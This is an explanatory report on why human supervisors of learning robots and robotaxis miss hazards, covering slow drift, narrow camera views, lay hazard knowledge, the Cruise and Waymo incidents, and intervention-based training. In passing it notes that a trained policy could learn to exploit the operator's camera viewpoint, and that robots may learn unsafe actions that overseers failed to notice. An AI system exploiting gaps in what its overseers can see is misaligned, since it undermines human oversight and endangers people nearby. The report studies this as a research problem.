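Failing to notice a slowly developing fault is often reasonable. A system that is 90% reliable makes about ten mistakes in 100 answers, give or take three, and one that is 85% reliable makes about fifteen. Even someone who counted perfectly would need many answers to tell them apart. After 20 screens, the fitted chance that someone reported a 10-point drop in reliability was only about 14%, regardless of the starting level.

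A robot's operator probably has a harder job than the participants, who checked every answer and knew to look for a decline. A robot can behave dangerously many times without making a visible mistake. Training may make the job harder still, because an operator who has watched a policy improve has good reason to treat the next odd movement as a one-off.

### Would a slow drift ever trigger a takeover?

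In the progress model from the previous section, slow faults can go unnoticed because they leave recent progress above the level at which the operator is likely to take over. Suppose the task value normally rises by 0.004 a step, and the operator becomes likely to take over if the gain over the last ten steps falls below 0.02. A healthy robot gains 0.04 in ten steps. A drift that takes 0.001 off each step's gain reduces the ten-step gain to 0.03, which is still above the threshold. After 200 steps the drift has left the task value 0.2 lower than it would have been, but the takeover probability has never risen above its ordinary level. A sudden loss of 0.2 immediately brings the ten-step gain down to −0.16, well below the threshold.

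The model in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* adds up errors instead. The operator takes over when

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > θ

Here c is the cost of the robot's error at each step, w is how many steps back the operator remembers, and θ is how much error they tolerate. If θ is 0.1 and the drift again adds 0.001 a step, the total reaches θ at about step 100, but only if the operator remembers about 100 steps. The paper illustrates the model with a w of 30, which would keep the total at about 0.03 however long the drift lasted.

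| Takeover rule | Drift of 0.001 a step | Sudden loss of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step gain below 0.02 | Never triggers | Triggers at once |
| Total error above 0.1, window of 100 steps or more | Triggers at about step 100 | Triggers at once |
| Total error above 0.1, window of 30 steps | Never triggers | Triggers at once |

The result also depends on what the operator counts as an error. The calculation assumes that the operator counts the same small error at every step. If the operator instead judges the robot's total deviation, the error is 0.001 at the first step, 0.002 at the second, and so on. The sum passes 0.1 at step 14, even with the short window. A driver can judge a car's position this way by looking at the lane markings, but an operator watching a gripper has no comparable mark for how firmly it is holding the pot.

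The experiments with photographs and the couch favour a model with a short memory, either the progress model or the accumulated-error model with a small window. People did not reliably add up small changes, even over 12 seconds. This support is indirect, because the experiments measured whether people noticed a change in a picture, not whether they would take control of a robot. The word "never" in the table is too strong, because people did find some gradual changes and most pilots eventually responded to slow faults, especially when they had a reliable instrument to check. Slow faults are therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the operator can compare the robot only with how it looked a moment ago.

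*Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) combines the two ideas in one model. In the model, a pilot predicts what each instrument should show and compares this with the reading. Because the predictions partly follow slow changes, a slow drift leaves smaller differences than a sudden failure. The pilot adds up these differences until there is enough evidence to declare a failure, so a slow drift takes longer to detect but can still be caught. The model also adds noise to the readings because the pilot has to divide their attention between several instruments.

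People may wait to intervene even after they notice a drift. In simulated driving experiments for *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, human supervisors sometimes saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. They sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash.

If the operator steps in only just before a vehicle hits a tree, the policy may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on its path. To measure the effect of such delays, the researchers used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data, with an expert policy in place of a person. The humanoid's runs failed about three times as often after training on the most delayed takeovers as after training on the earliest ones.

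## Which dangers does the operator's camera view hide?

A remote operator gets only what the robot's cameras capture and the interface displays. Some dangers therefore never show on the screen, whereas a weakening grip leaves at least a faint trace. *Attune* (2026) describes how people who monitor delivery and rescue robots watch camera feeds for long stretches.

### Outside the frame and behind the arm

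Researchers often compare working through a robot's camera to looking into a room through a keyhole. The picture may be sharp, but it covers only a small part of the scene. Someone standing in the room also sees only part of it at a time, but can glance around, hear things behind them and remember the layout from when they walked in.

A remote operator may have no prior knowledge of the site, especially with a rescue robot in a building nobody on the team has entered. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) points out that operators in unknown places discover the layout and obstacles only while driving, and that narrow views leave them with an incomplete mental model of the site.

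The robot's own body also blocks part of the camera's view. Suppose the kitchen robot's forearm is 10 cm wide and passes 30 cm in front of the camera. By similar triangles, it blocks a strip one metre wide at a distance of three metres, which is enough to hide a child.

*SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a narrow view hinders people who steer a humanoid robot to collect training data. Ten operators, seven of them novices, did each task 20 times with each of three views. The conventional view, from a camera on the robot, was 110 degrees wide and 70 degrees high, which covers about a sixth of all the directions around the camera. Operators could turn this view by moving their heads. The second view, also from the robot, was much wider, and software kept it steady when the robot moved. In the third, operators watched the robot from outside.

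In one task, the robot dropped an object while walking. Operators took an average of 20.3 seconds to recover it with the conventional view, 15.1 seconds with an outside view and 11.1 seconds with the wide view. In another task, a target appeared away from the centre of the view, and operators took about 1.0 second to find it with the conventional view and 0.1 seconds with the wide view. The steadier picture probably accounts for some of the difference.

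The operators in this experiment searched for only one second, but they knew there was something to find, and they had repeated the drop so often that it must soon have stopped surprising them. An operator watching the kitchen robot push a door open has no reason to look for a hand behind it, and so may never start searching. The experiment shows how much a narrow view slows people who are already looking, so it probably understates the problem for operators who don't expect a hazard.

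More cameras help only if the operator can understand what they show. In Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li's *How People Use Active Telepresence Cameras in Tele-manipulation*, 16 people stacked plastic cups with their own hands while seeing the scene only through a camera. The camera was on their head, chest, working hand or other hand, or on a tripod across the table. The study used no robot, but the camera positions imitated those on real robots.

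People kept moving their heads to change the view even when the camera was on their chest or hand, where head movements had no effect on it. When they held the camera in the hand that was not stacking, they kept that elbow fixed 83% of the time on average. Most said they did this to remember where the camera was relative to their body.

The camera on the working hand was the hardest to use and gave people the least awareness of their hands and the cups. Robots that learn manipulation often have a camera in a similar place near the gripper. It shows the grasp in detail but makes it hard to keep track of the surroundings, so an operator would still need a second view like the one in the Q-OIL study.

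### Distance, force and the missing senses

A single flat image does not determine how far away things are. An object of width W at distance Z appears in the image with width

w = fW / Z

where f depends on the lens. A pan 20 cm wide at one metre therefore looks exactly as wide as a pan 40 cm wide at two metres. People usually work out the distance from familiar sizes, shadows and which object covers which. These cues are weaker when the object is unfamiliar or when nothing overlaps it. If a child's hand and the hot pan lie in nearly the same direction from the camera, the gap between them could be 5 cm or 50 cm.

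*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) reports that remote drivers struggle to estimate the distance to obstacles when the video lacks depth. Other problems it lists are darkness, sun glare, distortion near the edges of the picture, and mismatches where software joins the images from several cameras. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) adds that operators have to relate each view to the robot's body to judge whether the robot has enough clearance.

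A view that shows most of the room can still make it hard to judge whether a robot's finger is touching the wall. In SPOT's light-switch task, the robot had to turn round, walk to a wall and flip a switch. Operators succeeded every time with either view from the robot, both of which gave each eye its own image, but in only 8% of attempts when they watched from outside. Judging distance was not the only difficulty, as Fang and colleagues note that an outside view weakens depth perception and also makes steering harder when the operator turns.

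People make up for missing depth information by touching things. The cup stackers wore thick gloves that dulled their touch, yet all of them tapped cups to locate them. They tapped most often when the camera was on the working hand and least often when it was on the head, which suggests that touch was supplying what the picture lacked. An operator who only watches a robot cannot use touch this way.

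Contact force is nearly invisible on camera, so a gentle touch and a push that could injure a hand can look almost the same. If a worktop gives by one millimetre for every 50 newtons and the robot presses on it with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg load, the surface moves two millimetres. That is two pixels in an image that is 1,000 pixels wide and covers one metre.

An ordinary camera also does not record heat or smell. Metal glows visibly only above roughly 500 °C, so a hotplate at 200 °C can look the same as a cold one. Gas has a warning smell but no colour, and an overheating cable may smell before it smokes. If the feed has no sound, the operator also misses the hiss of a leaking air line or the footsteps of someone approaching. These examples come from physics and everyday experience, not from studies of robot operators. Extra sensors could detect some of these dangers, but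 the operator would still need to see the readings.

### The same kitchen from two heights

Even when a danger is in the frame, the camera's position can affect whether people recognise it. The best evidence comes from child safety. In *Identification of household dangers by parents from adult versus child visual perspective*, Vane, Fullerton and Sapién (2021) showed 106 parents in a children's emergency department videos of a bedroom and a kitchen, each with five staged hazards. They filmed each room with a head-mounted camera, once from an adult's height (173 cm) and once from a three-year-old's (91 cm). They randomly assigned each parent to one height, muted the sound and asked the parents to name the hazards they saw.

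Parents who watched the kitchen from a child's height named a median of 4 hazards, compared with 3 from an adult's height. In the bedroom the median was 3 for both groups. The difference in the kitchen came from two objects:

| Kitchen hazard | Named from adult height | Named from child height |
|---|---|---|
| Open cupboard with chemicals | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Large bucket on the floor | 3.7% | 63.5% |
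| Step stool beside the counter | 59.3% | 48.1% |
| Pan with its handle turned outward | 88.9% | 78.8% |
| Steaming cup | 57.4% | 90.4% |

The bucket appeared in both films, but only 2 of the 54 parents who watched from adult height named it. Parents were randomly assigned to a film, so the two groups should have known about equally well that a small child can drown in a bucket. Most of the gap between the groups must therefore come from the films. Slightly fewer parents named the stool and the pan when they watched from the lower height, although those differences could be due to chance.

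Height may not explain the whole gap either, because Vane and colleagues used one film per room and height. The way the adult and the child happened to walk and turn their heads could have made the bucket easier or harder to notice. The parents were also searching for hazards, whereas a robot's operator usually is not.

The film raised the recognition probability q for the bucket from about 4% to 63%. If a robot's operator had the same recognition probabilities and an ordinary takeover rate of 2%, the chance of a takeover would rise from about 6% to 64%, even though the robot's behaviour and the operator's knowledge would be the same in both cases. A policy could also learn to exploit the camera's viewpoint.

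### When the robot and the operator sense different things

The robot and the operator may sense different things. The robot may have force sensors, joint readings and cameras that the interface does not display, while an operator in the same room can see, hear and smell things that no sensor records. A danger can therefore go unsensed by the robot, the operator or both, and the training data will differ in each case. "Sensing" here means only having access to a signal, not recognising it as dangerous.

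| Who senses the danger | Kitchen example | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A hand behind the door, before the door touches it | No sign of the danger and no takeover |
| Only the robot | The same hand, once the door presses on it and the motors have to push harder | A sign of the danger, but no takeover |
| Only the operator | A child whom an operator in the room hears running up behind the robot | A takeover, but no sign of the reason for it |

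When neither the operator nor the robot senses the danger, the recording is the same as one of safe work. Suppose a hand is behind a door once in every 100 openings. Even if an investigator later identified that one opening, the policy could not learn to recognise such cases, because the sensor readings from that opening would match those from the other 99. It could only learn to open every door more carefully.

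When only the robot senses the danger, the recording shows unusual resistance in the motor readings and an operator who let the robot continue. This is the most misleading of these recordings, because it gives the policy an example of continuing despite a signal it could have used to recognise the danger. It is also the easiest to correct, since someone who later checks the motor readings can find the moment and relabel it.

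*ASAP-MO* (2025), which describes robots for dangerous missions, gives an example of such a gap between the robot's sensors and the operator's display. To mark a radiation source on the operator's map, the system has to combine a camera detection with a scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When the robot is close to a source on the ground and the lidar points parallel to the floor, the scan misses the spot where the camera detects the source. The source then never appears on the map, so an operator who relies on the map may think the area is clear.

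If only the operator senses the danger, the takeover is correct but the policy cannot learn what prompted it. Suppose the robot approaches a doorway 20 times at 0.4 metres a second, and once the operator hears a child and stops it. The sensor readings are the same all 20 times. A policy trained to minimise the squared error learns the average of the recorded speeds, (19 × 0.4 + 0) / 20, or 0.38 metres a second, so it will approach every doorway slightly more slowly and still not stop for a child.

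HG-DAgger's mathematical model assumes an expert who sees everything, so the only mismatch it allows is one where the robot lacks evidence that the expert has. A remote operator supervising a robot with many sensors often lacks evidence that the robot has.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows that a vehicle can record a danger before the people supporting the vehicle learn of it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath.

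Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the published investigation:

| Time after the taxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The taxi starts moving again |
| Within seconds | Remote staff in Arizona receive a three-second clip of the collision |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to live video and sound |
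| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good |

The clip covered only the collision, so it did not show the taxi dragging her. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The Autopian quotes the technical report as finding that the system briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. At first, then, the only evidence that she was trapped was in the taxi's sensor data, which its software did not interpret correctly.

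That changed when the remote staff connected live. According to notes from later interviews, one saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps. Another saw that the taxi was already pulling over. By these accounts, the staff perceived much of what was happening.

How much the remote staff understood is less clear. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*, reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Cruise interviewed two of them about a week after the crash, but had laid them off by the time outside investigators wanted to speak to them. Neither remark in the notes mentions a person under the taxi. Other employees learned of the dragging only early the next morning.

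Better perception alone could not have prevented the dragging from starting. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again, too short a time for anyone to assess the scene and respond. Someone who connected at the five-second mark would have had less than four seconds left before the final stop. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed clearance from the remote staff before moving again. The system's design had made acting in time, the last of the five steps before a useful takeover, almost impossible.

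Unlike a robot in human-gated learning, the taxi had no operator supervising it continuously, so the seconds before the remote staff connected cannot count as an operator's decision to let it continue. But if an engineer labelled every moment without a human response as acceptable, the start of the dragging would be labelled acceptable too.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote operator can also fail to recognise a danger when the vehicle asks about it. On 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, reports that the bus was facing the car on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The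 car asked Waymo's remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

NTSB does not explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what was on the agent's screen. It was daylight and the weather was clear, but other traffic was passing the bus and could have blocked part of the view. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle. Or the agent may have had a clear view but overlooked the signals, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The question asked about both the type of vehicle and its signals, so a mistake about either could have led to a "No". NTSB was still investigating the cause when it released this account in March 2026, and does not appear to have published a later report by early December.

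The agent's working conditions make a quick, narrow judgement likely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo both told a US Senate inquiry that their remote staff advise a vehicle when it requests help but do not drive it. Waymo says its agents do not monitor cars continuously. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. An agent who joins this way has not seen the bus pull up or the children gather, and has to judge the scene from what the request shows.

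This arrangement resembles robot-gated learning. The car's question drew the agent's attention to the bus, which removed one common reason for missing a hazard, but the agent could still misjudge the signals. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this car acted on the wrong answer. Senator Markey's office cites the NTSB investigation as a reason to doubt such assurances.

The agent's one wrong answer does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traces earlier incidents to a software release from August 2025. The software wrongly determined that the cars were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved them out of the way. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles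 over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents in the regulator's latest inquiry happened after that fix, and that the regulator has not yet determined their causes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) includes the Austin case, in which the agent gave the wrong answer, in its account of that inquiry.

None of the published accounts shows Cruise or Waymo training a policy on the human response in these incidents. If Waymo did train on the Austin exchange without correcting it, the human's answer would be worse than no answer, because the record would pair images of a school bus's extended stop arms with a person's explicit statement that its signals were not active.

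## Which dangers do untrained people not recognise?

An operator who doesn't know that something is dangerous won't recognise the hazard even with a clear view of it, as with the wet cloth on the live power strip. Most of the evidence on how often people lack this knowledge comes from studies of homes, hospitals and building sites, in which researchers asked people to find hazards in photographs, mock rooms and simulations.

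### Answering a question and finding a hazard

Untrained people recognise many everyday dangers. In *Perception and awareness of unintentional childhood injuries among primary caregivers of children*, Inbaraj, Sindhu and colleagues (2020) showed 302 people in rural Vellore district, south India, ten photographs of children in risky situations and asked whether each situation could lead to an injury. More than 80% said yes to each of eight photographs, including 91% for an infant playing with household chemicals and 88% for a toddler near a bucket of water. The lowest figures were 76% for an infant with a plastic bag and 66% for a barefoot child riding on the back of a bicycle.

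The task was easy because people knew from the question where to look, and because all ten photographs showed a hazard, so anyone who always said yes would have got a perfect score. But Inbaraj and colleagues also asked what kind of injury could happen, and most people could answer. Of all participants, 86% gave an adequate answer for the bucket and 68% for the plastic bag. These results count against any general claim that untrained people don't recognise danger.

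People do much worse when they have to find the hazards themselves. In a study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Joanna Gaines and David Schwebel asked adults to put stickers on anything that could endanger a toddler in a mock living room, bedroom and bathroom (HealthDay, 2009). Parents of toddlers marked 47% of the hazards, day-care workers 37% and health-care professionals 29%. These scores probably understate what people knew, because the hazards included fixtures such as the toilet as well as medicines and marbles. Someone may know that a toddler can drown in a toilet and still not think it deserves a sticker. Gaines and Schwebel also say they had no benchmark for a good score.

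An operator's job is closer to the sticker task, since nobody asks operators whether the power strip is dangerous. When asked about a bucket, 88% of the Vellore caregivers recognised the danger, but only 4% of the parents who watched from adult height in the camera-height study named a bucket unprompted. The people and pictures were different, but the gap is so wide that asking directly probably explains much of it. An operator's recognition probability q can therefore be far lower than the share of people who know about the danger.

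A simulation partly separates the hazards that people fail to find from those they fail to understand. In *Evaluating Home Healthcare Workers' Safety Hazard Detection Ability Using Virtual Simulation* (Lavender, Polivka and colleagues, 2019), 49 people searched a virtual home by clicking on objects. After each click, the software asked whether the object was a hazard. Thirty-one participants worked in home care, with an average of 13 years' experience, and the other 18 were students of nursing or occupational therapy.

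| Hazard | Did not click on it | Clicked, but said it was not a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Frayed cord on a fan | 45% | – |
| Electrical outlet hanging out of the wall | 37% | – |
| Smoke alarm that does not work | 24% | – |
| Two heating appliances on one outlet | 20% | 18% |
| No sign warning that oxygen is in use | – | 22% |
| Oxygen tubing lying on the bed | – | 16% |
| Tap water that is too hot | – | 42% of those who clicked |
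| Overfilled cupboard | 41% | – |
| Unlabelled squeeze bottle | 14% | One person |

The last column is better evidence of missing knowledge. Someone who didn't click on the frayed cord may not have known it was dangerous, or may not have noticed it in the corner of the room. The people who missed the cupboard never opened its door, so they didn't see what was inside. Even the figure for tap water is uncertain, because a screen cannot convey heat.

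The search was also easier than an operator's, because objects lit up as the cursor passed over them.

### What the viewer has to know

People recognise some kinds of danger much more often than others. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) gave 287 workers two photographs each from a set of 16 and asked them to report every hazard. A panel of 17 safety professionals had already listed the hazards. On average, workers reported 60% of the hazards involving gravity, such as falls, and 43% to 44% of those involving electricity, temperature or moving objects. They reported only 15% of the pressure hazards, 9% of the chemical hazards and 5% of the radiation hazards, which included ultraviolet light from welding. The pressure and radiation categories had only five hazards each, so those figures are less certain. Workers may also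 have left out dangers they knew about but took for granted.

**Chemical hazards** can be hard to see. Bleach mixed with vinegar or ammonia can release gases that severely damage the lungs, but the liquids look harmless. *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 502 US adults in which 58% knew not to mix bleach with ammonia and only 35% knew not to mix it with vinegar. Respondents ticked statements they had heard were true, so some may have skipped a statement they knew. Most (82%) nevertheless agreed that they knew how to clean their home safely, and 19% had put bleach on food in the previous month. An operator who watches the kitchen robot pour vinegar into a bucket of diluted bleach may be confident that nothing is wrong.

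Untrained people recognise some **electrical hazards** more readily than others. Most people in the home-care simulation recognised a power cord near water as a hazard, which suggests that many adults would recognise the danger of the wet cloth if they stopped to think about it. Plugging two heating appliances into one outlet is a less obvious hazard. Two 1,500-watt appliances together draw 25 amps at 120 volts, but a standard American outlet can safely supply only 15. Both appliances may appear to work normally while the wiring heats up.

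**Stored energy** also looks harmless until something releases it. The pressure hazards on building sites included compressed gas cylinders and loose soil in trench walls. In a kitchen, a robot might start to force the lid off a pressure cooker. The pot is closed and still, so an operator would have to know that the pressure inside could throw hot food and steam across the room.

**Infection** risks are easier to recognise when the source is visibly dirty. More than 90% of the people in the home-care simulation identified spoiled food, a dead mouse and needles sticking out of a rubbish bag, but 16% overlooked an empty soap dispenser and 9% said it was not a hazard. This suggests that people could easily fail to correct a robot that wipes raw chicken off a worktop and then uses the same cloth on a plate, because the plate looks clean.

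**A particular person's vulnerability** may not be visible. *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock hospital room built for 90 nurses and nursing students. A scalpel lay within reach of a patient whose records showed that she had previously attempted suicide. She was also receiving a common painkiller, although blood tests in her records pointed to liver trouble.

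People who share a vulnerability can recognise dangers that others would probably overlook. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) reports that 15 of 17 interviewees with visual impairments considered a robot vacuum cleaner in the middle of a room a tripping hazard. A sighted operator might think the same robot was safely parked.

*SayDo* (2026), a test for AI models, uses hazards of this kind. Each of its eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks begins with a harmless instruction, and the danger is apparent only from a record, a label, the layout of the scene or something the robot has just done. *SayDo* does not report how often people recognise these hazards. The test always gives the model the clue, but an operator with only a video feed might never see the sample records or the patient's notes.

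### Dangers that come with the robot

Some hazards depend on how robots are built, so ordinary kitchen experience doesn't help people much to recognise them. The following examples come from mechanics and engineering, not from studies of operators.

A robot arm can hold less weight the further it reaches. A 4 kg pot weighs about 40 newtons, so it exerts a torque of about 12 newton-metres on the shoulder joint when held 30 cm away, and about 36 newton-metres at 90 cm. An operator who has just seen the robot lift the pot without trouble may not realise that it could drop the same pot when reaching across the counter.

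An off-centre grasp can fail even when the object is light enough. The gripper from the earlier example, with a force of 30 newtons per finger and a μ of 0.5, can support 30 newtons, three times the weight of a 1 kg saucepan. If the robot holds the pan by its handle, 15 cm from the centre of gravity, the weight also produces a twist of about 1.5 newton-metres. Two round fingertips with a radius r of 1 cm can resist only about

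2 × ⅔ × μ × N × r = 2 × ⅔ × 0.5 × 30 × 0.01 = 0.2 newton-metres

where N is the force of each finger and the pressure is even. The pan will tip and spill its contents. Most people know that a pan is harder to hold by the end of its handle, but they may not know how little twisting a small gripper can resist.

People can misjudge pinch points because the part of an arm that moves least can push hardest. A joint that produces 50 newton-metres of torque can push with 100 newtons at 50 cm from its axis and with 1,000 newtons at 5 cm. A hand near the slow-moving elbow may look safer than one near the gripper, although the elbow could crush it.

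A fall can cause hidden damage to a robot's battery. If the robot gets up and carries on, the operator sees a successful recovery, but a lithium-ion cell may be damaged inside its casing and can catch fire later.

A movement that was safe in one place can be dangerous in another. *Somatic Safety* describes a mix-up between two identical arms, one with open space below it and the other in a tighter spot with raised seating. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to know which arm the movement was recorded on and how much room that arm had.

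Evidence on whether lay people recognise these hazards is indirect. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people with no experience of robots mostly praised an eye-controlled arm and described the tasks, while people who regularly worked with robot arms talked about how it moved and about user safety. Concerns raised in the interviews included an emergency stop too far from the user, shaky movements and one accidental contact between the arm and a bottle. This fits the idea that novices pay less attention to robot-specific dangers, but open interviews show only what people chose to mention. A proper test would be to show novices and engineers the same off-centre grasp and ask them what could happen next.

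### Does expertise solve the problem?

Health-care professionals in the mock home marked far fewer of the things that could injure a toddler than parents did, although they probably knew more than most parents about treating injuries. Professional status alone is therefore not enough to make someone recognise hazards. According to HealthDay, formal schooling made no difference to people's scores, but people who had taken resuscitation courses or read parenting magazines did better. Knowledge of the particular setting seems to matter more than general education, although HealthDay reports no group sizes or margins of error.

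Relevant experience helps. In the mock hospital room, nurses with one to five years' experience found an average of 3.2 of the six obvious hazards, compared with 2.1 for students. But of the five hazards that required people to combine two facts, such as the painkiller and the blood tests, the experienced nurses found an average of only 1.3 and the students 1.0. Everyone had just ten minutes to read the records and inspect the room, so they may have missed some hazards for lack of time.

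Experienced workers can also miss particular types of hazard. The construction workers had an average of 13 years' experience but reported few chemical hazards. Uddin and colleagues suggest that workers may do better on falls, electricity and moving equipment because national safety campaigns concentrate on them. They did not test this, and it doesn't explain why workers scored similarly on temperature hazards, which the main training programme leaves out.

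"Expert operator" is therefore too vague a description of someone who supervises a robot. A robotics engineer may recognise a bad grasp immediately but know nothing about mixing cleaning products, and the reverse may be true of a professional cleaner. We can learn little about either kind of knowledge from the earlier finding that experienced operators take over later than novices.

### Unknown dangers and dangers that seem minor

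Some people fail to report a hazard because they don't know about it, and others because they consider it unimportant. In *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals*, Albert, Jeelani and Han (2020) tried to tell these reasons apart. They asked 45 graduate students to find hazards in photographs of building sites, then showed them what they had missed and asked why. After training in how to search, the students found 59% of the hazards in new photographs, up from 38% before the training.

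| Reason for missing a hazard | Times given before training | Times given after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped searching too early | 360 | 47 | −87% |
| Did not pay attention to it | 385 | 87 | −77% |
| Thought the risk was very low | 222 | 137 | −38% |
| Did not know the task | 114 | 79 | −31% |
| Did not know the tool or equipment | 121 | 101 | −17% |

Training in how to search helped people much less if they didn't understand what they were looking at. Albert and colleagues say they did not design the training to explain tools or tasks. After training, the reason students ticked most often for missing a hazard was that the risk seemed low. However, people cannot always know why they missed something. The number of missed hazards also fell by only about a third, so the students probably ticked fewer reasons per hazard the second time as well.

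The parents in the mock home also seem to have treated known dangers as minor. They marked 47% of the hazards when considering other people's toddlers but only 40% when considering their own. They are unlikely to have known less about marbles and medicines when thinking of their own children. The researchers explain that parents thought their own children knew better or were less vulnerable. An operator who has grown fond of a robot might make a similar allowance for it.

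The best-known research on lay and expert judgement concerns this second problem. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of activities and technologies such as driving and nuclear power. Experts' ratings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, while lay people's ratings also reflected how dreadful or unfamiliar a danger seemed. This work helps explain why an operator might tolerate a familiar kitchen risk but stop the robot for a more frightening, less likely one. It cannot show which hazards an operator would fail to recognise, because the researchers named each danger for the participants.

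A person can recognise a hazard and still consider the machine safe. The people with visual impairments who described the robot vacuum as a tripping hazard also rated it the safest of three kinds of robot, at 5.9 out of 7.

### Why the same person keeps missing the same hazard

An operator who does not know that an action is dangerous will keep missing the danger until someone explains it, whereas one who missed it through inattention may notice it the next time. Suppose half of all operators know that a certain action is dangerous, so q is 0.5, and one operator watches the robot perform it ten times. If the operator had an independent 50% chance of recognising the danger each time, the chance of missing it all ten times would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If recognition depends only on whether the operator knows about the danger, the chance is one in two, even over ten thousand occasions.

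Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between an operator's recognition of the hazard on one occasion and on another. It is 0 if every miss is an independent lapse and 1 if every miss comes from fixed ignorance. Over n occasions, the share that a randomly chosen operator recognises has the variance

q(1 − q) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More hours of supervision increase n, which shrinks only the second term. With q at 0.5 and ρ at 0.8, the standard deviation after 1,000 occasions is still about 45 percentage points. A long record from one operator therefore mostly reflects what that particular person knows.

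None of the hazard-spotting studies reports how often a person who missed a hazard once missed it again, so the value of ρ is unknown. But there are signs that experience alone doesn't always teach people to notice the hazards they miss. Lavender and colleagues describe an earlier project in which home-care workers used a safety checklist in homes that most of them had visited many times. One said that the hazards it helped identify "were there all along, right under my nose".

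People get little feedback on the hazards they miss in ordinary work. Albert and colleagues note that construction workers usually learn that they have overlooked a hazard only after an accident, and accidents are too rare to teach them much. If a wet cloth on a power strip gives someone a shock once in 1,000 times, 50 repetitions have a 95% chance of passing without harm. Each harmless repetition may make the operator more comfortable. A review of construction research in the American Society of Safety Engineers' *Journal of Safety, Health & Environmental Research* (2014) warns that experienced workers can become used to unsafe methods because they rely on past success.

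Adding operators helps more than adding hours, but only if some of them know about the danger. If five people each independently recognised gravity hazards at the construction workers' average rate of 60%, the chance that at least one would recognise a given hazard would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. At the 9% rate for chemical hazards, it would be 38%. The real figure could be lower if all five had the same training, because they would tend to miss the same hazards. People who label images for safety tests can miss them too, and *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) acknowledges that its labels came from a few non-experts.

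## What does a learning robot infer when nobody intervenes?

When an operator misses a hazard, the recording shows the robot continuing without intervention. Some training methods discard the stretches in which the operator did not take over, while others train the robot to copy its behaviour during them or count the lack of intervention as approval.

Suppose the kitchen robot lays a wet cloth over a live power strip twenty times, and an operator who does not know this is dangerous never steps in. The training method determines what the robot learns from these recordings.

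### Learning only from the corrections

HG-DAgger (2018) learns nothing from the periods when the expert does not intervene. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as adding the state s_t and the expert's action a_t to the training data if the expert intervenes at time t, and adding nothing otherwise.

The twenty runs without intervention therefore add no examples of the dangerous action or of a better one. The robot keeps putting the cloth wherever its policy would have put it before training on takeovers. Corrections of other mistakes may change this by accident, since the same neural network produces all the robot's actions. If the original demonstrator also laid wet cloths on power strips, the robot keeps copying that.

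This method does not treat a lack of intervention as approval, but it also learns nothing when operators who know what is dangerous choose not to intervene. It makes poor use of takeovers too. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) makes the same criticism of HG-DAgger, which does not use the timing of a takeover.

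### Copying what nobody interrupted

Robots work without interruption most of the time, so ignoring the periods when nobody intervenes wastes a lot of data. Mandlekar and colleagues (2020) kept this data but gave more weight to corrections. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) refined the idea in a system called Sirius, which sorts recorded actions into demonstrations, corrections, the 15 robot actions before each takeover, and all other robot actions. They chose 15 because the robot performs about 15 actions in the roughly two seconds their operator took to react.

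Each action in class c gets the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

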